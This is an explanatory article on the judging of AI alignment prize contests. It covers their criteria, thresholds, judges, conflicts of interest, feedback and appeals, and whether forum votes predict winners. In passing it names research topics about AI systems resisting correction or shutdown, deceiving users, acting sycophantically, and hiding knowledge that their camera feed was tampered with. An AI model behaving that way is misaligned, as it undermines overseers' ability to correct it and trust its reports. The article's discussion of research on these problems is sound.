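# Transparency, Feedback and Appeals in the Judging of AI Alignment Prizes

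## What alignment prizes are and why their judging is disputed

AI alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. Some of it is engineering, in which researchers train a model, measure how often it lies or complies with harmful requests, and look for training that makes it do so less often. Other work is closer to philosophy or economics, because it concerns systems more capable than any that exist, and researchers can only argue about how such systems would behave. An alignment prize is a contest that pays for alignment work, or for work on the size of the risk if advanced AI does not do what people intend. The sponsor is the person or organisation that sets the rules and promises the money. The entrant is the person or team that submits work, called the entry.

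The usual alternative to a prize is a grant, where the funder chooses among plans and pays before the work begins. *The Alignment Project*, a programme of the UK's AI Security Institute, offered up to £1 million in this way. In a prize contest, entrants do the work first, at their own expense, and the sponsor pays for the few entries its judges prefer. This suits a sponsor who does not know where good ideas will come from, but it leaves most of the work unpaid, which gives the losers an interest in how the judges chose.

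### The main contests

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano opened the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017, planning to give away $5,000. They tripled that sum because they received so much good work (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement*), and in April 2018 Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) raised the second round's pool as well. But in July they reported only 12 participants (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018), and they closed the prize after the fourth round because participation kept slowing (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019, *Announcement*). LessWrong's reference page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives the total prize money as $50,000, but the four sums it lists add up to $60,000.

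Larger contests followed. Alignment Research Center, a research group, paid for proposals on one technical problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced by far the richest contest. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) offered up to $1.5 million for a single analysis, but FTX's bankruptcy ended the contest. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, responded with a smaller contest, whose results appear in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). AI Alignment Awards asked for work on systems that learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended, and on systems that resist correction or shutdown.

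In the most recent case, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) chose winners from published research on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, rather than from contest entries. Harms described the awards as "only my single perspective" and hoped to give out over $60,000 more in December 2026.

| Contest | Dates | Sponsor or organiser | Entries | Awards | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
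| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | Nov–Dec 2017 | Mowshowitz and colleagues | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | Jan–Apr 2018 | Mowshowitz and Slepnev | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | Apr–June 2018 | Mowshowitz and Slepnev | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | July–Dec 2018 | Mowshowitz and Slepnev | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |
| ELK prize | Jan–Feb 2022 | Alignment Research Center | 197 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 |
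| Future Fund AI Worldview Prize | from Sept 2022 | Future Fund | – | none | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize on offer; cancelled |
| AI Alignment Awards | 2022–2023 | AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7, plus honourable mentions | about $66,000 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | Mar–May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | 135 | 6 | $225,000 |
| Corrigibility prizes | July and Sept 2026 | Corrigibility Research Fund | no call for entries | about a dozen teams | $75,000 |

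Sponsors in the table paid out about $700,000 in total, less than half of one of the Future Fund's top prizes. Most entrants won nothing, including 129 of the 135 entries in the 2023 contest, while the Alignment Research Center gave a full prize to about one proposal in six. A related contest, Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, is open now. It covers how AI systems treat one another and has a first prize of $20,000 and a deadline of 1 May 2027.

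People disagree about what the prize money is for. One reader of the second-round results objected to a prize for a 67-page paper that was already under way, because the point was to bring about work that would not otherwise exist. Another replied that good alignment researchers ought to have plenty of money, and that asking whether the prize led to the work would push every winner to pretend it had. There is little evidence from winners about whether it did. Vanessa Kosoy, who took first prize in the third round, thought that without the contest her essay would probably not exist, or would have come much later. Another reader considered writing more for the money and didn't. Part of the dispute about judging comes from this disagreement over purpose, since an entrant can easily deserve to win under one purpose and lose under the other.

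### Entries without an answer key

Some alignment work comes with a test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, compared training methods meant to cure faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They measured each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved. If *b* is the model's score on a safety benchmark before the training, *s* its score afterwards and *p* a perfect score, the measure is

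(*s* − *b*) / (*p* − *b*)

A method that raises a model's score from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues used this measure to show that the best methods from AI agents beat those of 28 experienced researchers. An entrant might object that the benchmark is only a proxy for the fault, but two people who run the same test should get about the same score.

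A conceptual entry consists of argument or analysis, with no test or answer key that settles whether it is right. The ELK prize fell somewhere between a scored test and pure opinion. Its subject was how to train a model to report honestly what it knows. Suppose a model predicts what a camera will show and has worked out that someone will tamper with the camera. Training might teach it to answer questions from its own knowledge, or to give whatever answer a human would give after watching the footage. The two answers match on ordinary footage and differ only when the footage misleads the viewer, which is when an honest answer matters most.

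The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a training strategy that survived every published counterexample. Outsiders can check much of that, but the center's staff still had to decide whether a loose proposal was precise enough to count and whether an idea was promising enough to deserve as much as $50,000. They told entrants that the "rules of the game" were not fully precise. No entrant received more than $20,000.

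The 2023 contest invited essays on how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost) is by 2043, or how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control is if AGI arrives by 2070 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Nobody can check the answers yet, so the contest had no test of whether an essay was right. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe. An essay could succeed by shifting a judge's estimate or by identifying a crux, meaning a belief that would change someone's conclusion if it changed. Success therefore depended on what a particular judge already believed. An argument that is new to a judge at 10% may be familiar to one at 45%.

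Schukraft, who announced the winners, could easily imagine "a different panel of judges reasonably selecting a different set of winners". Open Philanthropy (2023) also told a reader that the winning entries together had not moved the judges' views "a ton".

Mowshowitz and fellow judges gave $2,000 to an entry whose overall proposal they did not favour, because they found the philosophical ideas around it intriguing. That is a reasonable way to spend prize money in a young field, but it leaves losing entrants unable to tell from the list of winners whether the judges found an error, disliked the topic, or had heard the argument before.

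### The course of an entry

Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest had an announcement, which advertised it, and official rules, the legal terms that every entrant accepted. Where the two conflicted, the *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) prevailed. Judging criteria count as pre-registered if the sponsor publishes the standards and weights before entries arrive and does not change them afterwards. Open Philanthropy published weighted criteria in advance but kept the right to change the rules.

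Entrants had from 9 March to 31 May to upload an essay of at least 500 words. Open Philanthropy warned them that it would not acknowledge receipt. One or two judges then screened each essay blind, grading it to decide whether it would get a full reading. They asked whether it was a good-faith entry: original, recent, long enough, on the question, and not written by a computer program. They also had to ask whether it engaged critically with the academic literature, so screening already included a judgment of quality.

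Every essay that passed went to a second round, in which between one and four judges would score it and choose at least 24 finalists. Up to eight judges would then pick the six winners. Open Philanthropy planned to finish judging by about 31 August. It would email likely winners within five working days, and they would have ten working days to reply, with tax forms to follow. If one declined or proved ineligible, the prize could go to another entrant. Open Philanthropy planned to announce the winners publicly by the end of September, four months after the entry deadline. Winners could take the money by bank transfer or cheque, or direct it to a charity. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), the foundation's record of the award, gives the date as August 2023.

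For everyone else, the process ended with the public list. Open Philanthropy had promised an email only to likely winners, and entrants had accepted its decisions as "final and binding" by entering.

### What entrants object to and what they want

Entrants in alignment prizes have five recurring complaints. They suspect that nobody read their entry, or that a screener rejected it after a glance. They also complain that decisions come much later than expected, that losing entrants get no explanation, that sponsors change the rules after entrants have begun work, and that sponsors sometimes cancel a contest without judging finished entries.

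An entrant with one of these complaints may want any of three remedies. Transparency lets people see how the judges reach decisions, often through a statement of reasons, which is a public account of why the judges chose the winners. Feedback means comments to an entrant about their work. Contestability is how far an entrant can challenge a decision and have the sponsor reconsider it. Entrants usually do this through an appeal, a request to review the decision on procedure (a judge skipped half the essay) or on merit (the judge misunderstood it).

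A prize can offer transparency, feedback or appeals without offering the other two. Ines, an invented entrant, is a schoolteacher who spends six weeks on an essay about whether an AI system would resist a shutdown, and does not win. If the sponsor publishes the judges' names, the criteria, the finalists' scores and a page on each winner, she can see how the contest worked but not what anyone thought of her essay, which never reached the final. If the sponsor publishes only the winners' names, but a judge writes to tell her that her second argument assumes what it ought to prove, she can repair the essay, but she cannot tell why another one beat it, and the result stands. If the sponsor explains nothing and sends no comments, but lets any entrant ask for a second reader, Ines could get a higher score and collect $5,000 without learning what either reader saw in her work.

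These remedies also benefit different people. A published account is useful to anyone who follows the field, including people who never entered. Comments help the author who receives them, and a participant in the first AI Alignment Prize wrote that thoughtful comments "can almost be more rewarding than money". Only an appeal can change who gets paid, and if the prize pool is fixed, it may take money from another winner.

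The Future Fund was fairly transparent about what it would reward, but it offered entrants little feedback or chance to appeal. Beckstead and colleagues published their own probability estimates and the shifts in them that would earn the largest prizes, so entrants knew what to aim for. They also announced that they would not explain individual decisions or hear appeals. They planned to have an outside panel independently review some entries, but entrants could not demand a review.

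## Criteria and judges announced in advance

For the Future Fund, Beckstead and colleagues listed three propositions about AI, gave a current probability for each, and offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved a probability to a threshold. They offered $1.5 million for a larger move on two of the propositions.

| Proposition | Current estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
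|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential through loss of control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

The estimates were Nick Beckstead's own, and according to a footnote, his team and its funders might not share them. He meant them as odds at which he would bet on either side.

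Pessimistic entrants needed stronger evidence than optimistic ones to win the top prizes. The odds of a proposition are its probability *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and new evidence multiplies or divides them. A probability of 15% means odds of about 0.18. To win $1.5 million, an entrant needed evidence strong enough to divide those odds by about 5.7, lowering the probability to 3%, or to multiply them by 17, raising it to 75%. The gap was smaller at the $500,000 thresholds, where the factors were 2.3 going down and 3.1 going up.

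An entrant who reached no threshold could still win a prize. The fund promised $50,000 to each of the three analyses that most informed it and $15,000 to at least three more. It also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, or for the standard critique of the fund's position. It offered the most money for big shifts because these would have clearer consequences for its grants and be easier to recognise.

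The propositions were still imprecise, even though their thresholds were exact. One forecaster asked whether a future that is pleasant by today's standards, but worth 1% of what it could have been, counted as a catastrophe. Beckstead said it did. He said a future spoiled because AGI faithfully served someone with bad values did not count, although it would be "a really big deal".

Open Philanthropy asked almost the same questions in 2023 and set no thresholds. Judges scored each essay from 0 to 10 for uncovering considerations that changed a judge's beliefs (67% of the total) and from 0 to 10 for clarifying the underlying concepts (33%). Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, explained that a judge's beliefs could change even if their overall probability did not. Two judges may both put AGI by 2043 at 20%, but one spreads that chance evenly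 over twenty years and the other puts most of it in the next five. They would want to fund different work, so an essay that moved a judge from the first view to the second could score well.

This is more forgiving than a threshold, but it leaves the judge to decide how many points a shift is worth. Open Philanthropy did not explain in its official rules what earned a 6 or a 9. It warned that judges might find long essays harder to engage with and give them fewer points, so length was in effect a third criterion with no stated weight. Schukraft told one entrant, as a rough guide, that he would prefer three essays of 5,000 words to one of 15,000, and one of 5,000 to ten of 500.

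AI Alignment Awards chose criteria that describe the entry and not its effect on the reader. The official rules it first posted gave 25% for understanding a core problem, 50% for explaining how the proposal addresses that problem or otherwise advances the field, and 25% for setting out the proposal's limitations. An entry needed an overall score of 85 to leave the first round. On a scale of 100, that bar made every criterion compulsory, because a superb proposal that ignored its own limitations could get no more than 75. An entrant could check for that before submitting. (A reader found that these rules disagreed with the contest's website on length, deadline and judges. The organisers said that they had posted an old version by mistake, replaced it, and told entrants to trust the website.)

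The same organisers agreed that quantifiable criteria are better, all else being equal, but held that researchers had not yet defined problems such as corrigibility precisely enough to grade that way. This is consistent with publishing percentage weights, because a weight of 50% fixes how much a judgment counts but still leaves a judge to make it.

### How weights can pick the winner

Under Open Philanthropy's formula, an essay with a score of *b* for changing beliefs and *c* for clarifying concepts has the total

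0.67*b* + 0.33*c*

Suppose essay A greatly changes the judges' beliefs but is muddled, so it scores 9 for its effect on their beliefs and 3 for clarity. Essay B changes their beliefs less but is very clear, so it scores 6 and 9.

| Essay | Beliefs | Concepts | Total at 67/33 | Total at exactly two thirds and one third | Total at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 7.02 | 7.00 | 6.60 |
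| B | 6 | 9 | 6.99 | 7.00 | 7.20 |

Essay A wins under the published weights, but essay B wins comfortably at 60/40. A sponsor that read both essays before settling on 60/40 would in effect have picked the winner, though it would have appeared only to be setting a formula. Those weights would have sounded just as reasonable in the announcement.

The two essays tie when the weight on beliefs is exactly two thirds, so A wins only because someone rounded 66.67% up to 67%. Open Philanthropy kept sole discretion to pick the winner in a tie. Differences this small are plausible when 135 essays compete on a ten-point scale.

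However, fixed weights don't determine the scores that judges give. One extra point for beliefs is worth 0.67, more than twenty times the gap between A and B. A judge who prefers B can give it a 7 for beliefs instead of a 6 without breaking any rule. The judge need not be dishonest, since few people could say why an essay had changed their mind to degree 6 rather than 7.

Open Philanthropy also did not specify how to combine the judges' scores, though up to eight judges could sit in the final round. This matters more for judging changes in belief than for most criteria. An essay that overturns one judge's view but barely affects the other seven might get one score of 10 and seven of 2, for an average of 3. It would lose to a mildly interesting essay that gets 4 from every judge. If the purpose is to find considerations that could change the sponsor's mind, the first essay may well be the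 better find, and ranking essays by their highest score would have favored it.

### What a commitment in advance can fix

In science, pre-registration means that researchers publicly record their predictions and analysis plan before they see the results. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. One theory held that Americans, unlike other people, unconsciously treat work as a moral matter. Researchers recorded the competing predictions of this theory and seven rivals, then tested them on more than 5,000 people in four countries. One of the theory's three key effects did not appear. The other two appeared in the United States but also in other countries, contrary to the theory. Because the predictions were on record, nobody could defend the theory by claiming afterwards that it had never been specific to Americans.

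A commitment can also change how people read evidence. Tierney and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ebersole (2019) in which parents and people who expected to become parents judged research on whether home care or day care is better for children. One study assigned children at random, and the other matched similar children statistically. Ebersole asked some participants which method they thought was more valid before they learned the findings. Participants who had not committed to an answer rejected the method and findings of a study that contradicted their beliefs. Those who had committed did not show this bias. Ebersole had predicted the effect, and the sample was large.

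Hiring is a closer parallel to a prize, though the evidence there is less secure. In experiments that Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published in 2005, evaluators filled stereotypically male jobs such as police chief. A candidate's sex mainly affected what the evaluators thought the job required, such as toughness or communication skills, and they shifted those requirements to favour men but not women. A prize judge would do something similar by liking an essay and then deciding that clarity was what mattered all along. Tierney and colleagues chose this finding for retesting against rival explanations, so it is better treated as an illustration of the risk than as proof.

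Publishing the weights early prevents anyone from doing that by changing the formula. It also lets entrants see what to work on. Ines, the schoolteacher with an essay on shutdown, could have seen in March 2023 that clear concepts alone would earn her at most 3.3 points out of 10.

But Ebersole's participants committed themselves to a criterion that anyone could check, because a study either assigned children at random or it did not. "Changes a judge's beliefs" is just as public a criterion, but the only evidence that an essay has met it is the judge's own report. If Ines loses, she has no way of checking how the judge applied the criterion, even though she could read it before she started.

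Ebersole's commitment removed the influence of judges' prior beliefs, whereas Open Philanthropy's main criterion measures how far an essay moves judges from theirs, so an excellent case for what a judge already believes may earn little. Reading order also matters. If Ines and another entrant make the same new argument, a judge who reads her essay second has already changed their mind, so her essay doesn't change it further.

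Judges could make some of this visible by writing down their estimates before they open the first entry and again after each one. The Future Fund published its starting probabilities, which are the first half of such a record. The full record would not prove that a judge was sincere, but it would keep the judge from misremembering a starting point and show whether an early essay had already received the credit for an argument that later entries also made.

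### Entrants who do not know the sponsor's cruxes

Beckstead asked readers of the contest announcement, which he wrote with colleagues, to predict why the contest might fail to change the fund's mind. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he felt stuck because he did not know the fund's cruxes. He had begun an essay arguing that the risk was high, but he thought Beckstead had probably read the same arguments. Their disagreement presumably came from some other belief, which Habryka could not address without knowing what it was.

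Beckstead suggested starting with a report by Joseph Carlsmith, to which he was sympathetic, that breaks the risk from power-seeking AI into premises and gives each a probability. Showing that some of those probabilities should be much higher or lower would probably change his view, and arguing for a different set of premises with its own probabilities might too. He described using a blend of models to estimate the date of AGI, with wide uncertainty about how much computing power would be needed. The fund wrote "We don't know" in the announcement in response to the general question of what could substantially alter its views.

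The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist wanted an explanation of why earlier criticism had failed. The fund relied on reports by Tom Davidson, which outside experts had already reviewed. In nostalgebraist's reading, all three reviewers of one report were strongly negative, as were two of the three academic economists who reviewed the final version of another. One of those economists put the probability of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". If reviews like these had changed nothing, a new entrant would not know why all the earlier attempts had failed.

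Davidson replied that he had published a response to every review. He also thought nostalgebraist had overstated the hostility. Two of the three reviews of the first report objected to excessive precision, or to the use of a single probability, and did not argue that the estimate was too high or too low. He accepted that the two economists thought explosive growth was much less likely than he did, and said his responses explained why he still disagreed.

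Davidson's reply answers the charge that nobody had dealt with the critics, but it answers less of the complaint about the contest, because he was explaining his own beliefs and entrants had to persuade Beckstead. Nostalgebraist had also asked for an example of a critical review that had changed someone's mind at the fund, and Davidson did not give one.

In another exchange, Zach Stein-Perlman said he believed there were decisive reasons to expect AGI sooner and to think catastrophe more likely, but he did not know the fund's cruxes. Michael St Jules asked why a decisive argument would need them. Stein-Perlman answered that he could write one with a great deal of work, but it would mostly point to evidence that Beckstead already knew and found less persuasive than Stein-Perlman did. An entrant with a new fact can therefore do without the cruxes. They matter most to entrants who disagree with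 the fund about the weight of familiar facts, and most people well informed enough to compete were probably in that position. Yonatan Cale worried that the fund might receive only rebuttals of things it did not believe, and conclude that nobody had found a flaw despite the $1.5 million on offer.

The Cluelessness Critiques Competition of 2026, a contest outside AI, offers a partial remedy. It invited critiques of an argument by Anthony DiGiovanni, who holds that our evidence about the long-run effects of our actions is too coarse to show which of two actions does more good. The organisers' announcement listed the named premises from DiGiovanni's summary of the argument, and entrants had to say whether they were attacking a premise, attacking the inference, or accepting the conclusion and proposing what to do about it. Two weeks after the launch, the organisers opened an "ask me anything"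 thread in which DiGiovanni would answer questions chosen to help people write better entries.

Publishing a list of cruxes takes little effort, and any sponsor with a written argument to defend could do it. It works less well for a panel. Open Philanthropy's judges disagreed widely about how likely AGI was by 2043, and judges who disagree that much are unlikely to share a list of cruxes.

### Thresholds and one-sided argument

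The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected to the thresholds. Two essays might each move the fund halfway to a threshold, in which case neither would win, or only the second would. Two good essays that moved it in opposite directions might cancel out and both lose. He also thought a small chance of a huge prize was a poor incentive, because most people would prefer a guaranteed tenth of the money to a 10% chance of all of it. An entrant with evidence on both sides also had a reason to leave out the evidence for one side.

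For example, suppose Ines has found evidence that divides the odds of catastrophe by three, and other evidence that doubles them. If she presents both, a judge's estimate of 15% falls to about 10.5%, still above the 7% threshold. If she presents only the reassuring evidence, and the judge doesn't already know the rest, the estimate falls to about 5.6% and she qualifies for $500,000.

Sempere wanted the fund to pay a fixed price for each bit of the shift, where a bit is evidence that doubles or halves the odds. Ines would then gain from presenting each piece of evidence, whichever way it pointed.

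Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small shifts are worth far less than their size suggests. He imagined a funder who divides a budget between work that helps if AGI comes soon and work that helps if it comes late, and who thinks the two equally likely. If the return on each kind of work diminishes logarithmically, the best division of the budget matches the probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that AGI comes soon and *x* the share of the budget spent on that case. The value of the budget is then

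*p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*)

and it is highest when *x* = *p*. When *p* moves from 0.5 to 0.5 + *d*, the funder who re-divides the money gains approximately 2*d*². A shift of one percentage point is worth 0.0002 on this scale, and a shift of ten points is worth 0.02. Ten times the shift brings a hundred times the benefit, since the funder moves ten times as much money and each dollar improves ten times as much. Lukas Finnveden noted that the example depends on logarithmic returns but thought that the rough pattern holds more widely.

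Sempere accepted that large shifts may be much more valuable, but he distinguished what the fund would value most from what it should pay people to do. Paying people for information is harder to game than paying them to change someone's mind.

Cotton-Barratt's argument supports payments that rise steeply with the size of the shift, but it does not support paying nothing below a threshold. Under a rule that paid in proportion to the square of the shift, an essay that moved the fund halfway to a $500,000 threshold would earn $125,000. He suggested basing the total prize money on the combined shift and then dividing the credit, which accounts for essays that succeed only together. The fund's fine print had partly covered this by allowing partial credit, at the fund's discretion, for entries that jointly triggered a prize. It did not address one-sided argument, and a steep curve has the same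 fault as a threshold in that respect.

Others complained that the thresholds left out people who agreed with the fund. Pablo, another commenter, pointed out that an analysis that made the fund surer of its estimates could also change what it did, for example by leading it to spend sooner. Beckstead called this reasonable, but said that the best test of a view is the best argument against it and that accommodating Pablo's point would complicate the contest.

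### Questions that the criteria favoured or left out

Beckstead and colleagues had announced that they might be focusing on the wrong aspects of AI and wanted to hear about it if so. Michael Dickens pointed out that they offered no prize for showing this. An essay could show that the fund had the right probabilities but the wrong priorities and still not meet any threshold for a prize. He added that the fund's priorities also depended on how much it would cost to solve the problem. He thought it would be very hard to cut the risk estimate from 15% to 1.5%, but much easier to change the estimated cost by a factor of ten, which would affect the cost-effectiveness of the fund's grants just as much.

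Beckstead answered that the fund had started with something it could communicate and judge relatively cleanly. A probability gives entrants a definite target, but a sponsor's decisions may depend more on another number.

Open Philanthropy received a milder version of the complaint after it picked the winners. Ted Sanders, an entrant, counted five winning essays on catastrophic risk and only one on AGI by 2043. He had expected three winners on each question, but then reread the rules and saw that Open Philanthropy had promised only two first, two second and two third prizes. In a comment on Schukraft's announcement of the results, he wrote that if the judges cared more about risk, entrants would have liked to know beforehand.

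The count is weak evidence of a preference. If good essays were divided evenly between the questions and the judges had no preference, five or more of the six winners would still fall on the same question about 22% of the time. There may also have been more essays on risk, or better ones. But Sanders identified a gap that Open Philanthropy could easily have closed. The rules AI Alignment Awards first posted reserved at least three final prizes for each of its two questions. Open Philanthropy could have done the same, or told entrants that the prizes would go to the highest scores whatever the subject.

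### Who should judge

The sponsors of both large contests on AI forecasts kept control of the judging. The Future Fund said it focused on its own probabilities because this would teach it the most, not because it considered itself an authority. It planned to add a panel of outside forecasters as a check. Open Philanthropy used only its own employees and contractors as judges.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected each time. He asked the Future Fund to include someone less worried about AI than its usual circle, because people find it hard to evaluate views far from their own. He later made a longer case to Open Philanthropy, arguing that groups that select their own members and talk mostly online are prone to groupthink, and that a contest judged inside such a group would probably confirm what its members already believed.

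He also said that a foundation that wanted to advance knowledge of a subject would put at most one or two of its own people on the panel and fill the other seats with leading scientists, academics and people from industry. It would leave the contest open for at least six months, accept research papers of ordinary length, and hide names during review. Open Philanthropy's contest was open for less than three months, and its announcement discouraged essays of more than 5,000 words.

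Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink. In the discussion under his and Favaloro's announcement, he said Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but decided against them, because the essays were meant to update its own thinking and outsiders would find it harder to represent that thinking. He conceded that the staff might miss an excellent point if it came in an unfamiliar style. He was also working on a separate project that brought in people who disagreed about the risk, to find out why they disagreed.

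The commenter Larks argued more bluntly that Open Philanthropy would gain nothing from appointing a social conservative as a judge if the winner persuaded her with arguments that its staff found unconvincing. On this view, a foundation that wants variety should look for it when hiring staff and inviting people to enter.

This is a correct reading of the published criterion, since no outsider can report whether an essay changed the beliefs of Open Philanthropy's staff. Thorstad answered that the criterion itself was at fault, because a contest can look either for arguments that are compelling or for arguments that Open Philanthropy finds compelling. David Mathers went further, suggesting that a foundation could commit to acting on the judgment of a suitably diverse group instead of its own. If that group is more likely to be right, "we want to update our own opinion" is no reason to keep the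 judging in-house.

That would be a large commitment, because the foundation would hand over some control of its grants. It also assumes agreement on who belongs in the group, which is much of what the two sides dispute. A sponsor can reasonably judge for itself if it only wants to know whether its staff have missed something, but it has a much weaker case for doing so if it presents its winners as the best work in the field. Open Philanthropy made the more modest claim when it said that another panel might have chosen differently.

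Thorstad had predicted that the contest would probably not shift the group's views much, and the judges later said that the winning essays had not changed their views much. This result is consistent with his diagnosis, but it is equally consistent with the staff having already considered the best arguments, or with the essays not being very good.

AI Alignment Awards was also criticised for a lack of outside expertise. Its website named Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth as judges. Critics from machine learning thought that a panel with so few established academics would put off the researchers whom the field most needed to attract. One guessed that more than 60% of the people in his laboratory would take it as a sign that those worried about alignment knew little about machine learning or looked down on academic science. The organisers replied that very few people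 had thought hard about the contest's two problems, and that some of the judges had been lead authors on early papers about both. They called the panel reasonably but not extremely well credentialed, and invited suggestions for more judges.

### Anonymous judges and judges with a stake

Open Philanthropy kept its judges' names secret so that entrants would not aim their essays at any one person's beliefs. It disclosed the range of the judges' estimates and the two departments they came from, and said that its published work on AI broadly represented their views. Beckstead, by contrast, had made his name and estimates public, and one reader thought it odd to spend so much on changing one person's mind.

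Keeping judges' names secret discourages flattery, but it also prevents entrants from finding out whether a judge wrote the report their essay attacks or has worked closely with a rival entrant. Open Philanthropy barred its employees, their families and their households from entering, but its judging rules did not require judges to withdraw from scoring an entry by a friend or a critic. The rules specified blind grading only for the first round, and the announcement strongly encouraged entrants to post their essays publicly, so a judge in a later round could easily know who had written an essay. A sponsor can keep judges' names secret and still publish a rule on when they must withdraw.

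The Cluelessness Critiques Competition had the opposite problem, a conflict of interest that everyone could see. PhilEvents' *CFP*, the call for entries, gave a deadline of 14 August 2026 and listed Macroscopic Ventures as the funder of the prizes. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) confirmed on 29 August that the judges were DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Andreas Mogensen. DiGiovanni therefore helped to choose the best criticism of his own argument. Clifton had worked with him on related research and was grants director at Macroscopic Ventures. Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, had written on the subject before but had no part in DiGiovanni's work.

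When a reader asked whether this would muddle the judges' incentives, an organiser agreed that it was not ideal. He said he had tried to recruit other experts without success, and these three had the expertise and were willing to put in the time. That is believable for a contest that drew 76 essays and whose ordinary essay prizes totalled about $5,000.

The results do not show whether the conflict of interest did harm. First prize went to Elliott Thornley for a direct challenge to DiGiovanni's argument, so a critical essay could win. But the organisers had also offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry, such as a critique strong enough to justify rejecting the conclusion. Aldred and Tremlett reported that the judges withheld this prize because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. An author can readily notice when a critic has misread him, but is a poor judge of whether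 the critic has refuted him. DiGiovanni could have advised on the large prize without voting, although that would have left only two voting judges, one of them his collaborator.

One winner, Magnus Vinding, dealt with a different conflict on his own initiative. He had interacted with all three judges before, so he published his essay under a pseudonym because he thought blind review would be fairer. The rules allowed pseudonyms, but the organisers wrote that this benefit had "totally escaped" them when they designed the competition.

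## Which entries are read, and how long decisions take

The Future Fund did not promise to read every entry. Beckstead and colleagues told entrants that the fund would rely partly on other researchers, and on people it trusted, to decide which essays deserved serious attention. Entrants had to publish their work on the Effective Altruism Forum or one of two similar sites, or let the fund post a link to it there. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and readers of its forum vote posts up or down. The fund expected that an essay that won a large prize would be praised or recommended before it was read closely.

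The fund's outside forecasters would not have solved this problem. Their job was to find entrants whom the fund had wrongly denied a prize, but they would look only at a selection of entries with many upvotes or nominations. The fund's judges and the forecasters would both have missed an essay that readers hadn't noticed, for the same reason.

Geoffrey Miller, commenting on the announcement, defended the use of votes. He expected hundreds or thousands of entries, and thought that votes and comments on forums with many experts would help the judges find exciting essays without obvious flaws. Guy Raveh replied that the experts on those forums mostly agree with the fund about AI or are more pessimistic, so their votes would introduce a large bias. That would be a serious fault because the fund ran the contest to find out whether it was wrong about AI.

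A commenter called Finngoeslong wanted the fund to commit to reading every entry, even if an intern only skimmed each one for ten minutes. At that rate, 1,000 entries would take about four working weeks. Finngoeslong was much less likely to write an essay that might go unread, and wrote that half the winners of another contest, the Cause Exploration Prizes, had "essentially no karma/engagement" (karma is the forum's vote score) and had not been expected to win by forecasters.

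### Whether votes find the winners

The Cause Exploration Prizes were a 2022 non-AI contest in which Open Philanthropy asked for new problems to fund. Smith (2022), in *Cause Exploration Prizes*, announced one first prize, three second prizes and 20 honourable mentions from more than 150 good-faith entries. Open Philanthropy put all the good-faith entries on the forum, where the topic page, *Cause Exploration Prizes*, shows each entry's points from votes. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had run a tournament on which four entries would win the main prizes.

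| Winner | Prize | Posted | Forum points | Rank by points | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organophosphate pesticides | $25,000 | 9 August | 116 | 2nd | most likely to win |
| Violence against women and girls | $15,000 | 6 June | 270 | 1st | 4th most likely |
| Shareholder activism | $15,000 | 3 August | 69 | 13th | no bets in its favour |
| Sickle cell disease | $15,000 | 17 August | 28 | about 50th | no bets in its favour |

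Finngoeslong was right about the forecasts for the four main prizes but exaggerated the lack of votes. The shareholder activism entry is in the top tenth of entries by points. The sickle cell entry has few points, but two thirds of all entries have the same number or fewer. These counts are from later, so both entries may have had fewer points when Finngoeslong wrote.

Votes did help predict which entries would win a prize or an honourable mention. A commenter from Manifold, writing under the forum copy of Open Philanthropy's announcement, *Cause Exploration Prizes*, reported that nine of the ten entries with the most points had done so. By later counts, the figure is seven of ten. Ten entries picked at random would have included one or two such entries.

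Votes are a good way to find some strong entries quickly, but they are a poor reason to leave the others unread. By the later counts, a judge who read only the 24 entries with the most points would have missed 11 of the 24 winners on Smith's list, including the one on sickle cell disease. Reading the top 48 would still have missed six. Finngoeslong's "half" is therefore about right for a judge who reads no more entries than there are prizes, though the missed winners had some votes.

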